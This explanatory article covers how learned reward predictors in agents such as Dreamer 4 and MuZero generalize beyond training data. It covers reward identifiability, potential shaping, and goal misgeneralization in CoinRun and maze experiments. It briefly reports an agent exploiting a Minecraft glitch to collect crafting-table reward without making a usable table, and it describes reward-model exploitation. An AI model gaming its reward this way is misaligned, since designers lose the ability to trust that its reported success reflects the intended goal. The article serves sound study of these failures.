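# How learned reward predictors generalize beyond their training data, and which ends they give an agent

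## What is a learned reward predictor, and how does an agent use it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical score, the reward. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a reward, which its designers have arranged to be high when things go well. Some agents also learn to predict the reward. A reward predictor, or reward head, is the part of such an agent's network that takes in a description of a situation and outputs an estimate of the reward there.

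Predictions are useful because they take few resources to make. A robot that can predict where a movement would lead, and how much reward it would bring, can learn from the movement without making it. But engineers can fit the predictor only to rewards from a limited set of situations. It still outputs a number for every other situation, and many reward functions that agree throughout training give different values elsewhere. An agent trained on those numbers may become skilled at pursuing something that nobody intended.

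### The parts of the agent

In the video game Minecraft, for example, the player explores an open world, gathers materials and crafts tools from them. Getting a diamond takes many steps: the player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, build a furnace, smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and do a good deal of digging.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, give the standard definitions in a few lines. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, with everything that matters for what happens next. An action $a$ is one choice, such as a key press. The transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward to expect from taking $a$ in $s$. A policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to the actions in each state; it is the part that acts, and engineers often call it the actor.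 The discount $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The return is the sum of all future rewards after this shrinking, and the value function (or critic) gives the average return from a state under a given policy:

$$v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\,\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the action taken in $s$, $r_1$ is the reward one step later, and so on, with $\pi$ choosing every action. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

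Reward and value are easy to mix up. A player holding an iron pickaxe next to a diamond has earned no reward for the diamond yet, but the value of that state is high.

The agent starts out knowing neither $p$ nor $r$, so a model-based agent learns substitutes for both and computes with those. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *World Models* that specialists often use "world model" for the learned transitions and the reward predictor together, while other researchers use it for almost any general-purpose simulator. Because the two parts do different jobs, it helps to reserve "world model" for the part that predicts what follows from an action.

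The agent sees a screen, not the state, so the network computes an internal summary, the latent state, from the images so far. The other parts take this summary as their input. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in the Dreamer family of agents, in which small networks called "heads" take the latent state as input and one of them outputs the predicted reward.

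### True, received and predicted reward

People use "the reward" for three different things. The true reward is the function the designers intend, and it covers every situation. The received reward is the signal that reached the agent, or its training data, in the situations that came up in training. The predicted reward is the output of the reward head, which exists for any input.

True and received reward can differ during training. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent learning Minecraft exploited a glitch that triggered the reward for making a crafting table without producing a usable one. In that case, the reward signal was faulty. The puzzle about generalization concerns cases where every reward received in training matches the true reward, but the predicted reward differs from it in some situation that training left out.

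In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) use $u$ for the reward received and $r$ for the predicted reward. They also call $u$ the "true, observed reward", which treats the true reward and the observed reward as the same. That does no harm in chess, where an observed win is a real win, but the designer of a household robot would want to distinguish the two.

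### Dreamer 4: practice in imagination

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent from Google DeepMind. The agent had to learn to get diamonds without playing the game. It learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, which included the video, the key presses and mouse movements, and a log of game events. Training has three phases.

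In the first stage, the agent learns a world model and does not yet use rewards. One network compresses each video frame into a compact code. Another learns to predict each code from earlier codes and the player's actions. To train it, the researchers add noise to the codes and have the network restore them.

The second phase adds the reward head and the policy head. Hafner and colleagues used the event log to mark up 20 tasks, among them mining a log, crafting a stone pickaxe and mining a diamond. The reward for each is sparse and binary, which is to say that it is 1 when the relevant event happens and 0 the rest of the time. They then gave the network an extra input for the current task. The heads draw on this input together with everything else in the network, but the world model has no access to it, so its predictions depend on what the agent does and never on what task it has. To fit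 the reward head, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta)=-\sum_{n=0}^{L}\ln p_\theta(r_{t+n}\mid h_t),\qquad L=8$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $h_t$ for its internal summary at step $t$ (including the task), and $r_{t+n}$ for the reward recorded $n$ steps later. The head outputs a probability distribution over possible rewards, and $p_\theta(r_{t+n}\mid h_t)$ is the probability it gave to the actual reward. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, 0.9 adds about 0.1, and 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss a lot. The sum runs from $n=0$ to $n=8$ because the head predicts the present reward and the next eight together. A matching term for actions trains the policy head to imitate the contractors.

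Half of the training sequences in this phase show a player accomplishing a task, because successes would otherwise be rare. But all the sequences come from the recordings, and the formula does not cover situations that the recordings lack.

The third phase is training in imagination. The agent begins from a recorded moment, and from there on the world model generates what happens while the policy head picks the actions. The reward head marks each imagined step with a predicted reward $\hat r_t$, and a new value head marks it with an estimated value $v_t$. (Hafner and colleagues write a plain $r$ for recorded and predicted rewards alike; the hat is there to tell them apart.) These numbers combine into a return, working backward from the last imagined step $T$:

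$$R_t^\lambda=\hat r_t+\gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\right),\qquad R_T^\lambda=v_T$$

$R_t^\lambda$ is the estimated return from step $t$ onward. The factor $c_t$ is 1 while the episode continues and 0 once it has ended, which cuts off everything after the end. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.997. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between two ways of estimating the future: at 0 the formula takes one predicted reward and relies on the value head for the rest, and at 1 it adds up predicted rewards to the end of the sequence and uses the value head only there. (The paper prints $v_t$ inside the bracket. The standard definition has the value of the next state, because $v_t$ already includes the reward at step $t$.)

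The agent acts 20 times a second with a discount of 0.997 per step, so a reward loses half its weight in about 231 steps, or just under twelve seconds. A diamond twenty minutes away carries almost no weight. At test time, a fixed list of prompts therefore guides the agent in stages, from mining ten logs to crafting planks and eventually to getting the diamond.

The value head learns to predict these returns. The policy head learns from the advantage, $R_t^\lambda - v_t$, which measures whether things went better than the value head predicted. An action becomes more likely if its advantage is zero or more, and less likely if it is negative. Only the sign matters, so an overestimate of the reward that raises the advantage just above zero has the same effect as one that raises it far above zero. Another term penalizes the policy for moving far from a frozen copy of the imitation-trained policy.

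This third phase uses no recorded rewards. Apart from the pull toward human play, only the reward head and a value head trained on its output determine what counts as doing well. Before imagination training, the agent crafted an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of test episodes and never found a diamond. Afterwards, it crafted the pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven of 1,000 hour-long episodes. It had no room to improve on easy items such as logs.

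Engineers fit the reward head of such an agent on latent states computed from real observations, then apply it to latent states generated by the world model, which may look somewhat different. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) addresses this by also training the head on generated states. The world model runs forward along the recorded actions without seeing any further images, and the head must still predict the rewards that were actually received. Other researchers avoid the problem by not using a reward predictor where they distrust the world model. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a method for robots, the reward in imagination comes from a small classifier that judges whether a latent state completes the task. An imagined sequence stops once the classifier is more than 90% confident, so that the policy cannot keep collecting reward for a finished task. *Dream to Remember* trains no reward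 model for one of its world models because that world model proved too inaccurate to optimize a policy in.

After training, a Dreamer agent does not use predicted reward to choose actions. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026), which builds on Dreamer 3, describes acting as a single pass through the encoder, the recurrent core and the actor, without any imagination. Dreamer 4 is a possible exception. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* that its developers never published the rule by which the agent moves from one prompt to the next, and such a rule could in principle use the reward head's output.

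### MuZero: search at every step

MuZero, which DeepMind built for Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games, uses its predictions to choose actions during play. It has three learned functions. A representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a set of action probabilities.

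To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. Starting from the current hidden state, it uses the dynamics function to simulate an action, then another from the resulting state, and so on. It scores each path using the predicted rewards along it and the value estimate at its end, and later simulations concentrate on branches that score well or have high action probabilities. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari. MuZero then samples its real action in proportion to how often it tried each one during the search. The search may include plans unlike any MuZero has carried out, and MuZero relies on the reward predictor to evaluate those too.

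Training minimizes one combined loss:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[D_{\text{reward}}(\hat r_k,u_k)+D_{\text{value}}(\hat v_k,z_k)+D_{\text{policy}}(\hat p_k,\pi_k)\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The index $k$ counts steps into the hypothetical future, up to five, and each $D$ measures how far a prediction, marked with a hat, lies from its target. The first term compares the predicted reward $\hat r_k$ with the reward $u_k$ that MuZero received in actual play. The second compares the predicted value $\hat v_k$ with a target $z_k$, and the third compares the predicted action probabilities $\hat p_k$ with those the search produced, $\pi_k$. The last term, in which $c$ is a constant, keeps the weights $\theta$ small. In Atari the target $z_k$ consists of several rewards actually received plus a discounted estimate of the rest; in board games it is the final result. Dreamer 4's value head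 learns from predicted rewards instead. MuZero also keeps playing the real game while it trains, so new rewards correct its predictor, whereas Dreamer 4 trains only on recordings and gets no such correction.

MuZero uses its reward predictor while it acts, whereas Dreamer 4 uses its predictor only while its policy is being trained. Textbooks call these decision-time planning and background planning. If an engineer reversed the sign of every predicted reward in both finished agents, MuZero's next move in an Atari game could change, but Dreamer 4's policy would pick the same actions as before until someone reran the third phase of training.

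The contrast is a little less sharp than that. MuZero still played Atari well when Schrittwieser and colleagues limited it to a single trial per search, which amounts to letting the policy choose alone. They suggest that by the end of training the policy has learned most of what the search could add.

### Has a newer agent replaced Dreamer 4?

Other systems have surpassed Dreamer 4 at playing Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that language-model agents finished the game using programs they wrote. On Dreamer 4's own task, learning to find diamonds from recordings alone, Ryu and colleagues' system, Mirror, succeeded in 5.5% of episodes, against Dreamer 4's 0.7%. That is about seven successes in 128 episodes, and Ryu and colleagues had to devise their own division of the task into subtasks, but the gap is wide.

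Mirror, however, has no reward predictor, so it is not an example of how an agent uses one. One of its models generates a video of how the task should go, and another infers which actions would produce that video. Ryu and colleagues themselves still call Dreamer 4 the best world-model agent, and it remains the leading example of a policy trained by predicted reward inside a world model. The other recent candidates do not displace it. *Embodied Graph* (2026) presents a world-model agent that finds diamonds on a small training budget, but compares it with Dreamer 3 rather than Dreamer 4. Google DeepMind's newest world model, announced in October in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), is an interactive simulator, not an agent.

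### Off distribution: lost skills and wrong goals

A situation is off distribution when training contained no situations of that kind. The boundary is blurry, and some parts of an agent can generalize beyond it better than others. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of their world model on video from all of Minecraft's regions but gave it the players' actions only for the ordinary one, the Overworld. In the Nether and the End, which look quite different, it still responded to actions roughly 76 to 80% as accurately as a model trained with all the action data. This experiment tested the world model, so it doesn't show how well the reward head would generalize.

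Outside its training distribution, an agent can fail by becoming incompetent, for example by walking into walls or dropping its tools. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this capability misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their best-known case, they trained an agent on a platform game where the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles easily and ran to the end, often without the coin. Reaching the end was a correlate of the true reward, meaning a feature that accompanied the reward throughout training but might not elsewhere.

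How engineers should respond to a failure depends on which kind it is. A better world model should help an agent that can no longer act competently. But if the reward model is biased, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that a better world model can make things worse, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal. In reward-model exploitation, a third kind of failure, the search or the training process finds states that the predictor overrates simply through error, and the resulting behavior need not serve any goal.

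Researchers differ somewhat on how goal-directed a system must be to count as a case of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues require the policy to act in a goal-directed way, which they test formally. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, requires less. The system must be capable of what its designers intended, but its behavior in the new setting must be inconsistent with that intention and consistent with some other goal. The paper states explicitly that the system need not represent the goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it.

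Philosophers of desire usually use "end" in a stronger sense, for something an agent wants for its own sake. A means is something it wants for the sake of something else. A diamond hunter chops wood as a means and would skip the wood if diamonds lay on the grass. The reward head and the value head parallel this distinction only loosely. Predicted reward scores a state for itself, and value scores it mostly for what it leads to. But under the prompt to mine a log, Dreamer 4's training rewarded logs in their own right, and the finished agent doesn't use the reward head that scored them to choose its actions.

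Watching the coin agent during training also doesn't show whether it is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, because the two are always in the same place. The question may be underdetermined, meaning that one answer is correct but the evidence so far doesn't show which. Or it may be indeterminate, meaning that no fact makes either answer correct until the coin and the end of the level are in different places, in which case more evidence would not settle the question.

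## Why do the training data leave the reward open elsewhere?

A predictor with two weights is enough to reproduce the coin agent's situation. Suppose it receives two features. The coin feature $x_1$ is 1 when the agent touches a coin and 0 otherwise. The wall feature $x_2$ is 2 when the agent touches the wall at the end of the level and 0 otherwise. (Using 2 instead of 1 is arbitrary, but it will matter.) The predictor multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, with no constant term:

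$$\hat r=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

During training the coin always lies against the wall. The agent either touches both and receives a reward of 1, or touches neither and receives 0. When it touches neither, the predictor outputs 0 whatever its weights are, so those situations teach it nothing. Touching both gives a single condition:

$$w_1+2w_2=1$$

Infinitely many pairs satisfy the equation. The pair $(1,\,0)$ puts all the reward on the coin, and $(0,\,0.5)$ puts it all on the wall. The pair $(3,\,-1)$ gives the coin a reward of 3 and the wall a reward of minus 2, so an agent using it would avoid the wall where possible. All three pairs have zero training error. More episodes with the coin against the wall would not rule any of them out, because each episode would give the same equation.

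### The weights that training finds

Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is half the squared difference between prediction and reward, one step changes the weights by

$$(\Delta w_1,\Delta w_2)=\eta\,(1-w_1-2w_2)\,(1,\,2)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The middle factor shrinks to zero as the prediction improves. The direction stays at $(1,2)$, the feature values for coin and wall together, because no other situation produces an error. Starting from $(0,0)$, $w_2$ is therefore always twice $w_1$, and the only such pair that fits the data is $(0.2,\,0.4)$. This predictor rates the coin alone at 0.2 and the wall alone at 0.8.

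Now the designers, who always wanted the agent to reach the coin, move the coin away from the wall. The coin is 3 steps from the agent, the wall is 5 steps away, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either. With a discount of 0.9, a reward $n$ steps away counts for $0.9^n$ of its size. The coin is then worth $0.2\times0.9^3\approx0.15$ and the wall $0.8\times0.9^5\approx0.47$, so an agent that plans with this predictor goes to the wall.

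If the engineers had instead recorded the wall as 0 or 1, the condition would be $w_1+w_2=1$, and gradient descent would move along $(1,1)$ to $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The coin would be worth $0.5\times0.9^3\approx0.36$ and the wall $0.5\times0.9^5\approx0.30$, so the agent would go to the coin, even though the levels, rewards and training method are the same as before. In this layout, the agent goes to the wall instead once the wall's "on" value exceeds about 1.11.

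The second agent's predictor rates the coin and the wall equally, so the agent goes to the nearer one. Going to the coin makes it look as if it had learned the right thing, but it too would have gone to the wall if the coin had been 7 steps away.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the general result behind this calculation for linear predictors trained on squared error. Among all the weights that fit the data perfectly, gradient descent from zero (with very small steps) finds those with the smallest Euclidean norm. For two weights, this norm is $\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$. It is about 0.45 for $(0.2,\,0.4)$, 0.5 for the wall-only pair and 1 for the coin-only pair. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to produce the right prediction, so the smallest-norm solution relies more on such features.

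The starting weights also matter. *Deep learning* (2021) explains that from any other starting point, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to that point. If the weights had started at $(0.6,\,0)$, with the wall still recorded as 0 or 2, they would have ended at $(0.68,\,0.16)$, and the agent would have gone to the coin.

A real reward head is a deep network that learns its own features, and no formula this simple predicts where its training will end. Something other than the data still determines which solution training reaches. This is the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. We need experiments to find out which features a deep network's inductive bias favors.

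### When does the ambiguity matter?

A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that engineers seldom need to identify the reward function completely. They need every reward function that fits the data to give the same result for whatever they plan to compute.

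To make this precise, let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ the thing the engineers want, such as the best policy in some environment. The data are good enough if

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. A change to the reward that leaves $f$ the same is an invariance of the data, and one that leaves $g$ the same is an invariance of the application. The ambiguity is harmless when every invariance of the data is also an invariance of the application.

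In the coin example, $f$ gives the rewards on the training levels. If $g$ is the best route on those levels, the ambiguity is harmless, since every candidate leads the agent to the spot where the coin and wall meet. If $g$ is the best route on a level where the coin and wall are apart, the candidates give different routes. So the same data can be enough to determine the best route in one environment but not in another, and a perfect training score can't reveal the problem.

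In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) make a related distinction between two ways an agent's behavior can fail to determine its reward function. Representational unidentifiability is the inability to choose between behaviorally equivalent reward functions, which make the same policies optimal in every environment that has the same states. This is mostly a matter of notation. Experimental unidentifiability is more serious. It occurs when the observed behavior fits two reward functions that would lead to different behavior elsewhere, as with the coin and the wall.

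### Changes of unit and constant bonuses

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change an agent's decisions. Amin and Singh compare this to measuring reward in cents instead of dollars. They prove that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change decisions either. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which we get by subtracting 1 and dividing by 3.

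The result about constants holds for an agent that goes on acting forever. If the agent can end the episode, a constant bonus may change which plan is best. Suppose the predictor that rates the coin and the wall at 0.5 each also adds 0.1 to the reward for every step. Going to the coin is then worth about 0.61, because the agent collects three bonuses on the way. Going to the wall is worth 0.66, because the agent collects five. Wandering around forever is worth 0.90, so the best plan is never to end the episode.

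### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then, for every step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward. This is potential shaping. Suppose one square has potential 1 and all the others have 0, with a discount of 0.9. Stepping onto the square earns a bonus of 0.9, and stepping off it costs 1. The cost comes one step later, so the discount reduces it to 0.9, and the two cancel.

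The same thing happens for any potential. Over an endless sequence of states $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ the additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first one remains. All plans from the same starting state gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

Engineers use shaping on purpose to guide an agent toward a distant goal. Other kinds of guidance can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes a simulated bicycle agent that learned to ride in circles because it received rewards for progress toward its goal but no matching penalty for riding away. With a potential, the agent would have lost as much reward by riding away as it had gained by riding closer, apart from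 the discount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, besides positive scaling, shaping is the only safe change without further assumptions about the environment.

Episodes that end need one more rule, given in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026): every state in which an episode can end must have potential zero. If the wall had a potential of 0.2, the agent would get a bonus for arriving that would never be subtracted, because it never leaves. With equal ratings of 0.5, that would raise the wall's worth from 0.30 to 0.40 and draw the agent away from the coin. Constant bonuses cause trouble for the same reason. A bonus of 0.1 per step is potential shaping with a potential of minus 1 in every state, including the final ones, where the rule requires zero.

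Shaping makes it hard to infer an agent's ends from its reward function. Suppose the potential of each state is its value under the best policy. After shaping, the best action in any state earns 0 on average, every worse action earns less, and reaching the coin earns no special reward. An agent that maximizes this reward still goes to the coin. So two reward functions can place reward in quite different states and still make exactly the same actions optimal.

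These changes should not affect Dreamer 4's training in imagination either, at least if its value head is accurate, because the policy head learns from the sign of the advantage. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, and scaling only multiplies it by a positive number.

### Reward moved between outcomes

Some changes to a reward function are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal chance. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 2 for A and 0 for B. Both average 1, so while the chances stay equal, an agent that maximizes average return treats the action the same way under either function.

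Then the environment changes so that the action always leads to B. The action is now worth 1 under the first function and 0 under the second. If the alternative is a safe action worth 0.5, an agent maximizing the first function will still take the original action, while an agent maximizing the second will take the safe one.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ stands for the next state. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping their average fixed:

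$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big]$$

The definition includes the transition probabilities $p$, so a redistribution that is harmless under one set of probabilities might not be harmless under another.

In the example, B could have any reward $b$ as long as A had $2-b$, so once B is certain, the action could have any average reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, some redistribution of the original reward gives the action any chosen average reward. Even a tiny change in the probabilities is enough. With rewards of 101 for A and minus 99 for B, the average is 1 at even odds, and it falls to minus 1 when the chance of B rises to 51%.

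That example needs enormous rewards, though. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 2, the same shift in the odds could move the average by at most 0.02. The theorem covers all conceivable reward functions, including very strange ones. Designers who can rule those out are in a better position than the theorem implies.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with less extreme numbers. An agent moves on a slippery grid whose opposite edges join up. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any of the three rightward landings. A second gives minus 1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, which also averages 1. Both functions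 reverse the signs for leftward landings and give nothing for landing straight up or down. On the slippery grid, nobody could use the agent's choices to tell the two functions apart. On a dry grid, where the agent always lands where it intended, it goes right under the first function and left under the second.

Shaping has a similar weakness, because its formula contains the discount. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can reach a final state directly or through a middle state. Adding 9 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting 10 from the reward for leaving it cancel out at a discount of 0.9. At 0.8, the detour gains 1, and a large enough pair of changes could make it look better than any direct route.

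Skalse and Abate prove that, in a fixed environment with a fixed discount, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when scaling, shaping and redistribution turn one into the other. The whole order matters in practice because training seldom reaches the best policy, and two functions can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently. If the functions must also rank all lotteries over futures in the same order, including lotteries that no policy in the environment could produce, they can differ only by scaling and shaping.

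### What observed rewards settle

A reward predictor learns from the rewards themselves, so it can't rescale them. It has to output 1 where the coin meets the wall. It can't shape them either, since it is trained on the reward for each step separately. Skalse and colleagues show that an unlimited amount of such data determines the reward of every transition that can occur. The reward for transitions that never occur is completely free, a freedom they call a mask.

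Let $D$ be the set of situations that came up in training, and $R^*$ the true reward. The candidates are all the functions of the form

$$R(s)=R^*(s)+h(s),\qquad h(s)=0\ \text{for every } s \text{ in } D$$

Outside $D$, $h$ can take any value. With twenty unvisited states, each with a reward of either 0 or 1, there are more than a million candidates. Few of them differ from the true reward only by a change of unit or a potential, so most could make an agent act badly in some environment.

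The claim that the data fix the predictor inside $D$ is an idealization that assumes the network is flexible enough to match every observed reward and has trained long enough to do so. A network also can't fit each state separately, because changing a weight to fit one state changes the output for others. Training on visited states therefore also shapes the predictions for unvisited ones, and the coin example shows how much those predictions can depend on incidental details.

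Practice in imagination doesn't supply the missing reward information. A world model may generate a scene in which the coin lies far from the wall, but the same reward head predicts the reward for that scene. If the head predicts 0.2 for the coin alone, it will predict 0.2 for each of a thousand imagined coins, and nothing in the process will correct that prediction.

The data left several predictors possible, and training produced one of them. An engineer can give it the features of a coin without a wall and see that it predicts a reward of 0.2. Its outputs may or may not also settle what the agent wants.

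Redistribution can affect a reward predictor too, depending on its inputs. If the inputs include the outcome, the predictor can learn separately that A earns 2 and B earns 0. If they include only the state and the action, as in MuZero's dynamics function, the best single estimate is the average, 1. When the action starts leading to B every time, the predictor keeps estimating 1 until it gets new data. Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution vanishes if rewards depend only on the state and action, but that this assumption about the true reward may be wrong.

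Other kinds of data leave more of the reward undetermined. The table lists the main cases from Skalse and colleagues, who assume unlimited data and a fixed environment.

| What the learner observes | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The reward for each step | Rewards for transitions that cannot occur |
| The total discounted reward of each whole episode | Rewards for transitions the agent cannot reach, and shaping that has potential zero in the starting states |
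| The behavior of an agent that picks better actions more often, but not always | Rewards for transitions the agent cannot reach, shaping and redistribution |
| All the best actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

Episode totals don't determine how the reward is shaped, because they don't show when it arrived. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 on the second step gives the same total as a reward of 0.9 on the first.

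Another common source of training data is people's judgments about which of two stretches of behavior is better. A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one, provided that mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward grows. In the standard model of such mistakes, a judge might pick the better stretch 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1 and 95% of the time when it is higher by 3. We can then infer the size of the gap from the error rates. A perfect judge always picks the better stretch, so the data show only the order. The imperfect judge's advantage depends on the mistakes following the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues say that it would not hold for many other kinds of noise.

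All these results assume that the agent stays in the environment where the data came from. Skalse and colleagues write that if the new environment has very different reachable states, nothing can be guaranteed, and the learned reward will depend mostly on "the inductive bias of the learning algorithm".

### What behavior leaves open

An observer who sees only an agent's behavior, and never its rewards, has less evidence about the reward function. Ng and Russell gave this problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they identified the large number of reward functions that fit any given behavior as a key issue. A reward of zero in every state always fits, because it makes all actions equally good and therefore optimal. Observing more behavior can never strictly rule this function out, whereas a predictor trained on observed rewards can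 rule it out as soon as its data include a 1 and a 0.

Perfect knowledge of the agent's policy doesn't determine its reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) emphasize. It helps somewhat if the agent acts a little randomly and takes better actions more often, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even then, the observer can recover the reward only up to potential shaping, no matter how rich the data are. If the reward depends only on the state, the observer may be able to recover it up to a constant, but only in environments whose transitions meet a certain condition. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, and finds that the data still don't rule out shaping or changes to the reward in places the agent never visits.

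The observer also has to assume a rule connecting rewards to behavior, and that rule may be wrong. Skalse and Abate find that if the observer assumes the agent is perfectly optimal, the inference is not robust to any error in that assumption. Neither people nor most trained agents are perfectly optimal.

Seeing the agent in more than one environment helps a lot to identify its reward. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. This behavior fits two explanations: x may be the only square with a reward, or another square, y, may have a smaller reward, and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. When the walls are rearranged, the agent's choices show that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives the observer some idea of how the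 two rewards compare.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could build any environment would need very few to find an agent's rewards. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, by staying in one or moving to the other, and keeps the winners for the next round. This finds the state with the highest reward, and a similar knockout finds the lowest. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and a precision of about 0.01, around 21 experiments would be enough, because each one can test many states at once.

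Nobody has that much control over a real environment, so Amin and Singh also tested a more modest version in which the experimenter could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried 100 random mazes, one at a time, with various settings of a standard inference method. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points on average. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up, notes that most earlier work had also relied on a single fixed environment.

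Cao and colleagues similarly find that, for slightly random agents, watching the same agent under two different discounts, or in environments that differ enough, can remove ambiguity about the reward that more watching in a single environment cannot. But the environments have to differ in ways that help distinguish the possible rewards. A thousand new levels with different obstacles and backgrounds would not show whether the reward is for reaching the coin or the wall if the coin lay against the wall in every one.

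## What decides which goal a trained network picks up?

The two-weight predictor relied more on the wall because the wall's "on" value was 2 instead of 1. A deep network's inductive bias has more sources, including the network's layout, the format of its input, the training algorithm and the random starting weights. Most of what researchers know about their combined effect comes from training agents where the goal is correlated with something else, then separating the two and watching what the agents do.

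*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives three reasons why an agent might learn to pursue a correlate of the intended goal instead of the goal itself. The correlate may rest on simpler features, the network's design may favor those features, or the correlate may be denser, so the agent comes across it more often than the reward. The paper compares this to evolution, which selects people for leaving descendants but has left them caring more about things like food and love. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a network can even rely on an easy feature over one that predicts better. For example, a robot learning to pick up an object may rely on the background texture that usually accompanies it and ignore the object's shape.

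### The coin, the cheese and the yellow line

The coin agent played CoinRun, a game in which the only reward was 10 for touching the coin. The game generated new obstacles for every level, so the agent couldn't memorize a route. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced where it went. But the end of the level was always on the right, and an agent can always head right without recognizing coins, which may be why it learned to do that first.

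In a second game, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, so that the corner no longer predicted the reward exactly. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

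A third experiment removed location as a cue by training the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze. The agent was then tested in a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). It seemed to have learned the line's color rather than its shape.

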